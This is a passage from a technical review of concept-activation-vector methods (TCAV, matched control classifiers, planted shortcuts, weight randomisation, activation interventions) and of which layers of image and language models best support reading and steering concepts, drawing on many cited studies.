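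Matching removes most of this confounding. The researchers paired each photograph that had a high value for the target concept with one that had a low value, the same diagnosis and similar values for the other six concepts. The high and low groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.158 in any other concept. The 16 control classifiers were three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer for each of four concepts.

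The researchers compared TCAV with two other methods. The first used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into pictures. They had trained it to take a value for each of the seven concepts as input. They raised one concept's value from 0 to 1, kept the noise and the other values fixed, and measured how much the classifier's score changed between the resulting pictures, which are called counterfactual images. The second method regressed the classifier's scores on the concept values predicted for real photographs.

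The TCAV test used vectors fitted by logistic regression in a middle layer and a late layer of each network. Combining the two layers with two ways of choosing the concept examples and two groups of test photographs gave eight settings per network. TCAV passed if, in at least six of the eight, the target concept had the highest average score and that score differed significantly from that of random vectors.

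| Method | Targets recovered | Negative-control ratio | The same, adjusted for output scale | Correlation between networks trained from different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual images | 16 of 16 | 0.023 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| TCAV | 11 of 16 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.32 |
| Regression on predicted concepts | 16 of 16 | 0.025 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

TCAV recovered the target in 11 of the 12 ResNet-50s and in none of the four vision transformers. The Captum library's version, run with default settings and only in the late layer, failed on all three matched controls.

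The passing rule combines the two layers, so the count of 11 can't be used to rank the layers. Each layer contributed four settings, so a network could pass only if TCAV succeeded in at least two settings in each layer.

Averaging over tokens may have caused such a failure in the vision transformers. Rahman and colleagues fitted the concept vector to activations averaged over all the tokens, about 200 of them, but these networks usually compute the class score from only one token in the last block's output, the class token. In that block, the vector would then mostly describe tokens that no longer affect the score. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it would not account for failures in the middle block.

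### A classifier with nothing to find

Measured concept effects should also be small when a network has learned nothing relevant. To test this, Rahman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the melanoma photographs after shuffling the diagnoses. They divided the largest concept effect in this network by the median of the largest effects in seven real melanoma classifiers. They had set a limit of 0.25 for this negative-control ratio before running the test.

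TCAV's ratio was 0.65 in the middle layers and 0.90 in the last layers, both well above the limit. The last-layer figure partly reflects the 0-or-1 scores described in the previous section, because only average pooling and a linear step follow this layer in ResNet-50. The shuffled-label network's output varied much less than the melanoma classifiers' output (a standard deviation of 0.12 on real photographs, compared with 2.1 to 3.4), but a score based on signs can't reflect that difference.

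The other methods' effects do depend on the scale of a network's output, and this made their ratios look better than they were. After the researchers divided each network's effects by the standard deviation of its output, the ratios rose from about 0.02 to 0.47 and 0.45, which also exceed the limit. They concluded that a single shuffled-label network was not enough to distinguish the methods. They trained 17 more, and 11 of the 18 would have met the original limit with the counterfactual method. They did not run TCAV on the new networks, so the difference between 0.65 and 0.90 rests on one network and is weak evidence that the middle layers are better.

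The counterfactual method also had problems on the additional networks. Its significance test found a positive effect in 13% of cases with no melanoma signal. Judged by rank alone, 4 of the 18 networks would have passed as pigmentation detectors. The researchers then used a stricter measure, the target's effect minus the largest other effect, divided by the standard deviation of the output. This separated the shuffled-label networks from all the matched controls for pigment network and vascular structures, and from seven of the eight for pigmentation. The controls for a fourth concept, "regression structures", scored near zero.

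### What a known target leaves open

Researchers know what a control classifier was trained to detect, but not how it does so. For example, a classifier trained to detect pigment network might use some feature that always accompanies it. The training labels came from a neural network that also supplied the concept values for the diffusion model, so an error in that network could have made the controls and the generated images agree. Rahman and colleagues therefore repeated the test with labels from a second network, and the counterfactual method recovered all 12 targets for the three concepts with enough matched photographs. They did not run TCAV on these controls.

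Matching also makes the problem easier than it is in practice, because it removes the correlations that mislead methods based on association. The regression recovered every target in the matched controls, but its results for six real melanoma classifiers differed from those of the counterfactual test. The regression ranked vascular structures as most important, but in the counterfactual test they raised the melanoma score by an average of only 0.29, compared with 2.77 for pigmentation.

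Part of the disagreement came from the generated images. Raising "vascular structures" also lowered other concepts, which seems to have hidden some of the classifiers' response. The pigmentation result is better supported because it appeared in all 15 classifiers trained on the main dataset and all six trained on another, at about four times the average response of networks trained on shuffled labels.

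The counterfactual method changes the input and never uses a hidden layer of the classifier. Its score of 16 out of 16 is therefore evidence that an explanation can be faithful without coming from a hidden layer. Rahman and colleagues did not test linear concept vectors in pixel space, so the score is not evidence that those are faithful. The diffusion model is a non-linear model of how each concept looks, and building it took far more work than fitting a vector.

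### Planted signals

Researchers can also add an artificial signal to the training pictures of one class, so that a network learns it as a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to pictures the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the class with the planted signal, they counted it as reliant. In networks they counted as normal, fewer than 10% switched to that class.

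TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the analyst knew to test for them, but it was less effective for blur. In a study with 200 participants, TCAV was the only one of three explanation methods that helped people notice a shortcut, and it helped only when the shortcut was visible and the researchers had told them about possible shortcuts in advance. An analyst can't fit a concept vector for a signal that nobody has thought of, whichever layer they choose.

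Pahde and colleagues used planted signals to compare ways of fitting the vector. They began with points in two dimensions, where the true concept direction was (1, 0), and added noise along a diagonal. The mean-difference vector stayed on the true direction, while the classifier-normal vector turned away from it to cancel the noise. Their formula for the vector with the least noise gives the size of the turn. If the diagonal noise has variance 1 and lies at 45 degrees, and each coordinate has further independent noise of variance 0.25, that vector is

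(1, −0.5 / (0.25 + 0.5)) = (1, −0.67)

It lies 34 degrees from the true direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.83.

A second toy example had a class score that was unaffected by the concept. The score was x₁ − x₂, and the concept added equal amounts to both inputs, so the correct sensitivity was 0. The mean-difference vector (1, 1) gives exactly that. With a linear discriminant, the answer depends on where the unrelated noise lies:

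| Noise variance in x₁ and x₂ | Linear-discriminant vector | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 and 0.25 | (0.8, 4) | −3.2 |
| 0.25 and 1.25 | (4, 0.8) | +3.2 |

The network and the concept are the same in both rows. In each row, every photograph has the same sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. Pahde and colleagues found the same dependence on noise with a support vector machine.

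The tests on real networks also included images of artificial birds. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and the other parts were random, so a network could recognise the class only by that part. In the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the TCAV scores from mean-difference vectors were as far from 0.5 as possible for every class. Scores from classifier-normal vectors were closer to 0.5 on average, although most classifiers detected the part with over 90% accuracy.

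In ResNet18, every kind of vector did perfectly. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the network's response to the concepts, which was spread over the whole picture and therefore less vulnerable to noise. There may be a simpler reason. If the vectors came from the output of the last block, where only pooling and a linear step remain, the score would have to be 0 or 1 even for a random vector. The measure was the score's distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 would also count as perfect, even though it would mean that the defining part lowered the class score.

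### Removing a shortcut as a test of the vector

If a concept vector captures a shortcut, training a network to ignore that direction should make it stop using the shortcut. Pahde and colleagues tested this by training networks further with an extra penalty,

(∇h_l · v_l)²

which is the square of the concept sensitivity. One shortcut was a timestamp that they had added to 1% of the melanoma photographs in the training data. The table gives accuracy on test photographs that all carry the timestamp.

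| Network | No penalty | Best classifier-normal vector | Mean-difference vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

With the mean-difference vector, accuracy on photographs without timestamps fell by at most two percentage points. Its advantage was large only in VGG16. For a second shortcut, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, the best classifier-normal vector did as well as the mean-difference vector in EfficientNet-B0 and slightly better in the vision transformer. For real sticking plasters in skin photographs, the choice of vector made almost no difference, probably because the networks had relied little on the plasters.

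These corrections used one of the last three convolutional layers or, in the vision transformer, the last fully connected layer. In an earlier version of the study, Pahde and colleagues repeated the correction at every convolutional layer of VGG16, and mean-difference vectors did better in the layers near the output. They did not try correcting the raw input. Brightness would have been a good test there, because brightening a picture adds nearly the same amount to every pixel, so the change has a fixed direction in pixel space.

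A successful correction is good evidence that the vector points towards the shortcut. A failed correction is harder to interpret, because the vector may be wrong or the network may have learned to use the shortcut through another direction in the layer, which the penalty doesn't cover. Rahman and colleagues add that planted signals are artificial, so a method that finds a timestamp may still miss the medical structures that a classifier uses.

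### Randomising the weights

The weight-randomisation test mentioned earlier doesn't require a known answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights cumulatively, from the output layer down to the first, and also one layer at a time. In another test, they trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its explanations with those for the original network.

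Maps of the plain gradient changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU in the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were random. For a third group, the result depended on how the maps were compared. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for example, left the outline of a bird visible after several blocks were randomised, although the signs of the values no longer matched the original.

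For concept vectors, the outcome of the test depends on which weights one randomises and whether one looks at the vector or the sensitivity. The formulas for the network with two hidden layers give these predictions:

| Randomised weights | What changes at the input | What changes at layer 1 | What changes at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁ | gradient | vector, and indirectly the gradient | vector |
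| W₂ | gradient | gradient | vector |
| u | gradient | gradient | gradient |

The sensitivity can change in all nine cases, but an analyst who compares only vectors would conclude that the input layer always fails and that a hidden layer passes only when the random weights are below it.

With mean-difference vectors, the test gives the same result on both sides of an affine layer, because the proof that the two sensitivities are equal holds for any weights, including random ones. In the small affine network from earlier, the sensitivities at the input and in the hidden layer were both −0.5. Replacing the output weights (1, −0.5) with (−0.5, 1) changes both to −0.5 + 3 = 2.5.

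Testing the TCAV score requires several randomisations of the weights. At the penultimate layer, the score is 1 if u·v is positive and 0 otherwise, where u is the class's output weight vector and v is the concept vector. A random u is equally likely to make u·v positive or negative, so about half of all randomisations leave the score unchanged, even though the sensitivity depends entirely on u. An analyst who tried only one might wrongly conclude that the explanation ignores the weights. With ten, the chance that the score never changes is about 1 in 1,000.

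Passing a randomisation test is only a minimum requirement, because an explanation made of random noise that depends on the weights would also change. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can score well because it adds noise unrelated to the function. It also shows that randomising only the upper layers barely affects some statistics of the activations, so a low-noise explanation may properly keep some of its original form. For TCAV, an analyst should first measure how much the score varies across refits of the concept vector with the weights unchanged, then check whether randomising the weights changes the score by more than that.

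No published study seems to have randomised a network layer by layer and reported how its concept vectors and TCAV scores change. The closest test is the melanoma audit's network trained on shuffled labels, but that network had barely learned anything, whereas Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs to memorise the labels. Rahman and colleagues attached 300 random linear output layers to pretrained networks, which is equivalent to randomising u, but used them only to test the counterfactual images.

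The permutation test that Pfau and colleagues used shuffles the labels of the probe set and leaves the network unchanged, so it tests only whether the concept examples contributed to the score. They needed it because scores from shuffled labels vary more than TCAV's t-test assumes and are not normally distributed.

### Changing the activations

An analyst can go beyond the tiny steps of a concept sensitivity by altering the activations and running the rest of the network. With a vector v of length 1, the two usual changes are

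adding the concept: a′ = a + t v

removing the concept: a′ = a − (a·v) v

where t is the size of the step. If the class score hardly changes when the concept disappears, the layers above probably don't depend on that direction. If it changes a great deal, the output responds to the direction, but the analyst still has to show that the direction stands for the named concept. Pfau and colleagues' method RCAV uses the first kind of change.

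The altered activations may be ones that no input could produce. In the small XOR network, for example, the two hidden units respond to opposite differences between the inputs, so they are never both active. The input (1, 0) gives the activations (1, 0) and an output of 1.

| Change to the activations (1, 0) | Result | Output | Can an input produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector for "the bits differ", (½, ½) | (1½, ½) | 2 | no, both units are active |
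| Remove that direction | (½, −½) | 0 | no, a ReLU output is never negative |
| Switch x₁ off in the input instead | (0, 0) | 0 | yes |

Removing the concept gives the correct output for two matching bits, but that output comes from activations that the network can never have. The test would look like a success, although it doesn't show how the network behaves when the bits match.

Interventions often produce activations unlike the network's natural ones. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with three popular techniques, including one based on mean differences. It also proves that, for most shapes that the natural activations can form, swapping single coordinates between examples will eventually produce an unnatural point. For instance, if the natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1, replacing the first coordinate of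 (0, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

The unnatural part of a change is harmless if it lies in a direction that the later layers ignore, because it doesn't affect the output. Problems arise when the later layers respond to a direction that natural inputs hardly use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) discusses work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention succeeded through a dormant pathway of this kind, and notes that other researchers dispute how common the problem is. To test methods of detecting it, the study adds to real models pathways that have no effect on ordinary inputs, so that the misleading interventions are known.

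Classifier-normal vectors are more likely to cause this problem than mean-difference vectors. Suppose a concept raises one activation by 1 and another by 0.1, and the activations' standard deviations are also 1 and 0.1. The mean-difference vector is (1, 0.1), so adding it moves each activation by one standard deviation. The normal vector of a linear-discriminant classifier is proportional to the mean difference divided by the variances, so it points along (1, 10). A step of the same length in that direction moves the first activation by 0.1 standard deviations and the second by 10, far beyond any value the photographs produce.

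Analysts can check whether an intervention changes activations too much by comparing the change with natural variation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of a language model, the altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths changed by no more than 10%. But the activations of different inputs already had cosines mostly between 0.997 and 1 with one another, so a cosine above 0.99 is only weak evidence that the altered activations stayed within the natural range. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes another approach, moving activations along the curve on which natural activations lie instead of in a straight line. If that curve is the unit circle, for example, a straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves it and passes through (½, ½), which is inside the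 circle.

### Changing the picture

Adding a concept vector at the input can also produce an image unlike any the network was trained on. A pixel-space vector for "striped", for example, would lay a faint average of many striped photographs over the zebra. A person can see that such an image is unnatural, but can't tell this from a list of activations. One can also make a realistic edit, such as a small change in contrast, instead of adding a vector.

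Rahman and colleagues' work shows that generated images need a lot of checking. At first, 78.5–84.8% of a set of their test images had average colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. Correcting the starting noise reduced this to 6.6–13.3%. The correction mattered because colour alone could move a classifier's melanoma score by 0.84 to 2.49 on average. Changing one concept also changed others. When the researchers raised "pigmentation", a separate concept-detection network's scores rose by 3.2 standard deviations for pigmentation and 7.2 for blue-whitish veil.

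Changes at different depths also test different parts of the network. An edited picture passes through every layer, so the result includes every way the network uses the concept. A change at a hidden layer tests only the layers above it. If removing "striped" from a late layer has no effect, the network may still have used stripes earlier to compute something else that it passes on. Removing it from an early layer may have no effect because the layer contains other copies of the concept, like those that BlueDot's competitors found when they tried to hide a feature.

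The best way to compare layers is to change the photographs, as Pfau and colleagues did with contrast, and see which layer's sensitivities best predict the network's response. This gives every layer, including the input, the same target.

### The same concept from another set of photographs

All these tests use concept vectors from a particular probe set, and another set can give very different vectors. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, studied a ResNet18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They fitted vectors for the same 32 concepts to two probe sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. On average, the resulting classifiers ranked a photograph with the concept above one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal, but the two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

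| Concept | ADE20k ranking accuracy | Pascal ranking accuracy | Cosine similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6% | 93.0% | 0.267 |
| Box | 83.0% | 80.1% | 0.086 |
| Bag | 79.4% | 75.4% | 0.006 |
| Rock | 92.6% | 82.8% | −0.024 |

Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.08 are about 85 degrees apart. If a class's gradient pointed in a random direction, its sensitivities along the two vectors would have the same sign only about 53% of the time. Real gradients are not random, so the TCAV scores may agree more often, but such a low cosine similarity gives little reason to expect it.

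Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that the two collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The choice of collection also affected another method they tested, which explains classes by regression on the labelled concepts. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with ADE20k, and by playthings and roads with Pascal. They recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training data.

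In later work, Schnoor and colleagues argue that the choice of photographs without the concept is largely arbitrary, and they demonstrate the risk with an adversarial attack on TCAV. A larger sample makes the vector more stable, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* showed, but its direction still depends on where the random examples come from. For example, more photographs from Pascal would give a more precise vector for Pascal only. Computing the vector at the input layer doesn't remove this dependence either, unless a table column supplies the direction.

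A network may also not use the concepts that an analyst has labels for. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many labelled concepts were harder for a classifier to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. So a network may recognise bathrooms without first detecting these objects.

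## Where in a language model are concept vectors most informative?

The embedding layer is the lowest layer of a language model at which an analyst would normally fit a concept vector. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by its entry number in a vocabulary. Unlike pixel values, these numbers are arbitrary labels, so no direction in them could stand for a concept. The model's first step is to look up each token's embedding, a list of up to several thousand weights learned in training.

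If the analyst averages over all the tokens in each text, the mean-difference vector at the embedding layer reflects training, but its only information about the concept is which tokens occur more often alongside it. Looking up a token's embedding is an affine step, because it is equivalent to multiplying a list of zeros, with a single 1 at the token's entry number, by a matrix. The mean-difference vector is therefore this matrix times the difference in token frequencies between texts with the concept and texts without it. By the earlier proof, the sensitivity is the same before and after the step.

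### What the embedding layer cannot tell

The token "bank" has the same embedding in "She fished from the river bank" and "She borrowed from the savings bank". If an analyst fits a vector for "financial institution" to the embeddings of "bank" alone, the mean difference is zero, and no classifier can do better than guessing.

Later layers can separate the two meanings of "bank" because they contain attention, which brings in information from other tokens. Suppose the embedding of "bank" is (1, 0), and the next layer adds (0, −2) after "river" and (0, 2) after "savings". The activations are then (1, −2) and (1, 2), and the concept vector is (0, 4).

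Averaging the embeddings of all the words in the sentence would also reveal a difference, since "river" and "savings" have different embeddings, but the average does not depend on word order. For example, "not good but bad" and "not bad but good" contain the same words, so their averages are identical although their meanings are opposite.

Word counts alone can detect concepts nearly as well as vectors from hidden layers. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting and steering concepts in two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts for each layer. It measured detection by ranking accuracy, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. Some of the texts without the concept used related ambiguous words in another sense. Even so, a classifier based only on word counts averaged 0.914, compared with 0.942 for mean-difference vectors in hidden layers.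 In the deepest layer tested, the scores were 0.912 for word counts and 0.921 for the vectors. A language model had written the texts, and Wu and colleagues note that a word-count classifier benefits from statistical biases in such text. Like the control tasks described earlier, this baseline shows how much of a high accuracy an analyst could get without using the hidden layer.

### A running total

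After the embedding, each token has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the list. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the activations at a layer accordingly, as the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far:

h_l = e + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_l

Here e is the embedding and u_i is the update from layer i. The list of activations has the same length at every layer, whereas one layer of an image network may have ten times as many activations as another. An analyst can therefore directly compare concept vectors from two layers, or add the same vector at both.

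The sum also gives a clear meaning to the difference between two neighbouring layers. Let h be the activations before a layer, h + F(h) the activations after it, and ∇ the gradient of the output after it. By the chain rule, the sensitivity to a vector v before the layer is

∇ · v + ∇ · (F′(h)v)

The first term is the sensitivity to the same vector after the layer. The second is the extra effect that v has through the layer's computation. If the second term is zero, whatever the layer computes from the concept does not affect the output, at least for small steps.

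A direction can change meaning between layers even when the vectors have the same length. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues note that an older method, which decodes every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates, gives uninterpretable results in early layers. Their method corrects for changes in the coordinates. Analysts usually fit a new concept vector at each layer for the same reason.

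### Reading concepts at different depths

The best-known evidence that middle layers are the most informative comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which compared the activations at every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

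The usual explanation for why middle layers do better than the last ones is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. Skean and colleagues found some support for this in five vision transformers. Accuracy rose until the final layers in four of them but peaked in the middle in the fifth, AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of a picture. But this can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, also did better in its middle layers, while BEiT, which learns by filling in missing patches, did not.

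The tasks in that comparison used all the activations at once rather than single concept vectors. Sadeghi and Becker tested single concept vectors at ten depths in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The concepts included whether an answer to a question is true and whether a restaurant or shop review is positive. For truthfulness, ranking accuracy was 0.82–0.89 one eighth of the way through the models, peaked at 0.96–0.97 near the middle, and was still 0.94–0.95 at seven eighths. Sentiment followed the same pattern.

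These results only weakly support the view that middle layers are most informative. From three eighths of the way through the network onward, accuracy for each concept and model varied by no more than 0.04 across the layers tested. In LLaMA, a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer to a factual question, was most readable at the deepest layer tested, though by a tiny margin. Sadeghi and Becker did not test the embedding layer or the last layer.

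Some studies place the peak elsewhere. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews research on multilingual models in which correlations between languages grew until about three quarters of the way through and then declined. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in three models that accept text, sound and pictures. The emotions were easiest to detect in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, 81% of the way through Phi-4-Multimodal and 29% of the way through MiniCPM-o. The peak in Qwen2.5-Omni came from classifiers trained on sound or pictures and tested on text, so it may show where the three kinds of input have most in common rather than where emotion in text is easiest to detect.

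Gurnee and colleagues studied depth with a different method, which lists the words that an activation makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to produce, now or later. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists were mostly noise. Abstract concepts appeared in a later band of layers, and in the final few layers the lists switched to the next token. Concepts can still be detectable in early layers. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, classifiers already detected truthfulness with a ranking accuracy of about 0.9 a quarter of the way through.

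### Steering at different depths

Steering, described in the previous section, adds a concept vector to the activations while the model runs. In a language model, researchers often scale this vector to a fixed fraction of the activations' length and usually add it at every token the model writes.

In *AxBench*, layer depth affected steering much more than detection. A second language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 based on how well it included the concept and followed the instruction, and how fluently it read. The table compares the results for mean-difference vectors with those from asking for the concept in the prompt.

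| Model and layer | Approximate depth | Detection | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 40% | 0.948 | 0.297 | 0.698 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 80% | 0.946 | 0.178 | 0.731 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 50% | 0.955 | 0.322 | 1.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 75% | 0.921 | 0.158 | 1.072 |

Steering was clearly stronger at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model, though still far less effective than prompting. The concepts differed between layers, but those at the later layers were probably not harder, since prompting scored about the same or higher on them. Two layers per model are too few to show where steering works best.

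In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added concept vectors for 50 words, one at a time, to Claude Opus 4.1, a model made by Anthropic. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. When he added the vector at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, it reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When he added the vector in later layers, the model sometimes mentioned the word without first reporting an injection.

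In a second test, a different layer worked best. Lindsey put an unrelated word into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that word. Normally the model called it an accident. Adding the word's vector to the model's activations on the earlier text made it more likely to call the word intentional, and the effect was strongest slightly over halfway through the model's layers. Adding the vector at the layer that was best in the first test had no such effect. The best layer can therefore depend on the behaviour being measured, even in one model.

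Sadeghi and Becker found an even larger difference between tasks. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering increased the probability of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift from negative words such as "terrible" to positive ones such as "great". Both effects are changes in log-probability, but their sizes are not comparable with each other. The results for LLaMA were as follows:

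| Depth | Truthfulness, reading | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, reading | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 31% | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 44% | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 50% | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 62.5% | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 87.5% | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

In the other two models, steering for truthfulness had its largest effect 44% of the way through the layers and had also lost most of that effect by the deepest layer tested. Steering for sentiment worked best 87.5% of the way through Qwen and 50% of the way through Gemma. The steering steps were the same size relative to the activations at every depth, but their side effects on unrelated text may have differed, so the exact peaks are less certain than the overall pattern.

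The two ways of measuring success probably explain part of the contrast. Near the output, few non-linear steps remain, so an added vector shifts the score of each word by a similar amount in every context. This is enough to make "great" more likely than "terrible", but it does little to favour true answers over false ones, because the two often share most of their words. To make only the true answers more likely, the vector has to act early enough for later layers to combine it with the question.

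*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also found that the best layer depends on the task and the model. For refusing requests, it was layer 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model, and for sentiment it was 21, 16 and 15. Even at these layers, the "anti-steer rate", a measure of how often steering backfired, ranged from 0% to 71%.

### Readable after it has been used

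Practitioners often steer at the layer where a classifier detects the concept best. The next table compares the best depths for detecting and for steering in the models tested by Sadeghi and Becker and by Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Concept | Best depth for reading | Best depth for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | truthfulness | 44% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | truthfulness | 50% | 44% |
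| Gemma-3-12B | truthfulness | 50% | 44% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | sentiment | 44% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | sentiment | 56% | 87.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | sentiment | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | emotion | 100% | 74% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | emotion | 81% | 48% |
| MiniCPM-o | emotion | 29% | 54% |

Steering worked best earlier in the model than reading did in five of the nine cases, and later in the other four.

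It is less clear how much this matters. In the first six rows, steering at the best layer for reading would still have given 68–94% of the largest effect. Wang and colleagues report a much greater loss. In Qwen2.5-Omni, adding a vector for joy at the last layer raised the average probability of joy in the model's text by 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. Adding it at four earlier layers together raised the probability by 0.55, which they describe as about 26 times as much. But that ratio compares four injections with one, and the last-layer effect it divides by could be zero. Adding the vector at layer 18 alone is a fairer comparison. This raised the probability by 0.15, though the 95% interval also just included zero. In a larger sweep over single layers, the effect at layer 18 was 0.19.

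Wang and colleagues also conclude that steering works best in the same band of layers across architectures, from 48% to 74% of the way through the model. They tested only three models, which is few for such a claim. In one of them, MiniCPM-o, a separate test of steering towards joy found no clear effect, so the location of that model's peak may be noise. In the LLaMA and Qwen models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, sentiment peaked outside this band.

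A concept can remain readable after the model stops using it because the residual stream keeps old information unless a later layer removes it. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers. The first stores a concept, with some noise, and the second determines the output. At first, the second number is unrelated to the concept. A middle layer then adds three times the first number to the second, and no later layer uses the first.

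| | Before the middle layer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-discriminant vector | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Effect of adding it | 3 | 0 |
| Mean-difference vector | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Effect of adding it | 3 | 3 |

The discriminant is the same before and after the middle layer, because the second number adds no information about the concept beyond what is in the first. It is equally accurate in both places, but after the middle layer it points only along the first number, which the model no longer uses. The mean-difference vector still works for steering because it includes the result of the computation as well as the stored concept. But steering usually uses a step of fixed length, and a step of length 1 along (1, 3) raises the output by only 0.95.

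Sadeghi and Becker's results fit the first part of this example. They compared a range of vectors between a linear discriminant and the mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best vector for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best vector for reading was. But the mean difference was not always best for steering. For sentiment, a vector partway towards the discriminant had a 27–56% stronger effect at the main layer tested, although much or all of this gain disappeared when they used the same texts for reading and steering.

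Because of attention, information can also remain detectable at a token after the model has used it. In "The capital of France is", the model may copy what it needs from "France" to the last token in the middle layers. A classifier can still detect the country at "France" in the last layer, but changing the activations there can't affect the answer, because no attention step remains to carry the change to the last token. Those activations affect only the prediction of the token right after "France".

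Wang and colleagues found that steering in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose layers run from 0 to 27, peaked at about layer 19 or 20, and that classifiers reached 95% of their best accuracy at layer 20. A word for the intended emotion typically first appeared among the model's 50 most likely next tokens at layer 23. They argue that steering works best when the concept is present but the model has not yet settled on a word. A formula based on this idea matched the peak in Qwen2.5-Omni and came within one layer in Phi-4, but missed by nine layers in MiniCPM-o. The two successes are weak support because the researchers fitted the formula's two settings separately to each model.

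Steering can fail even at a layer that is early enough. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the researchers chose layer 9 because classifiers there were close to their best accuracy for every type of concept tested. Adding a classifier's vector at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour, and the effect on the activations faded within a few layers. When they steered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. They suspected that later layers had undone the single-layer change, which is possible because a layer's update to the residual stream can cancel what an earlier layer added.

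### How current studies choose a layer

Researchers choose a layer in several ways. The simplest is to fix the depth in advance, as Sadeghi and Becker did at about 44%, and check other depths afterwards. To read a concept from a model's activations, many choose the layer with the highest validation accuracy. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) splits its training data into five parts and tests a mean-difference vector on each part after fitting it on the other four. It uses whichever of the 32 layers has the highest average ranking accuracy, or the earliest if several tie. It chooses the layers for steering separately.

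A steering sweep tries many layers and strengths, which takes a lot of compute because the model has to write new text each time. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) reduces the number of runs by first ranking layers with d′, which conventionally measures the distance between two groups relative to their spread. With vectors fitted to averages over tokens, the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement, and the best of the top three achieved 100%. Testing one layer took 5 runs and testing three took 15, compared with 110 for the full sweep. The ranking was less reliable with vectors fitted to the last token, especially in Qwen.

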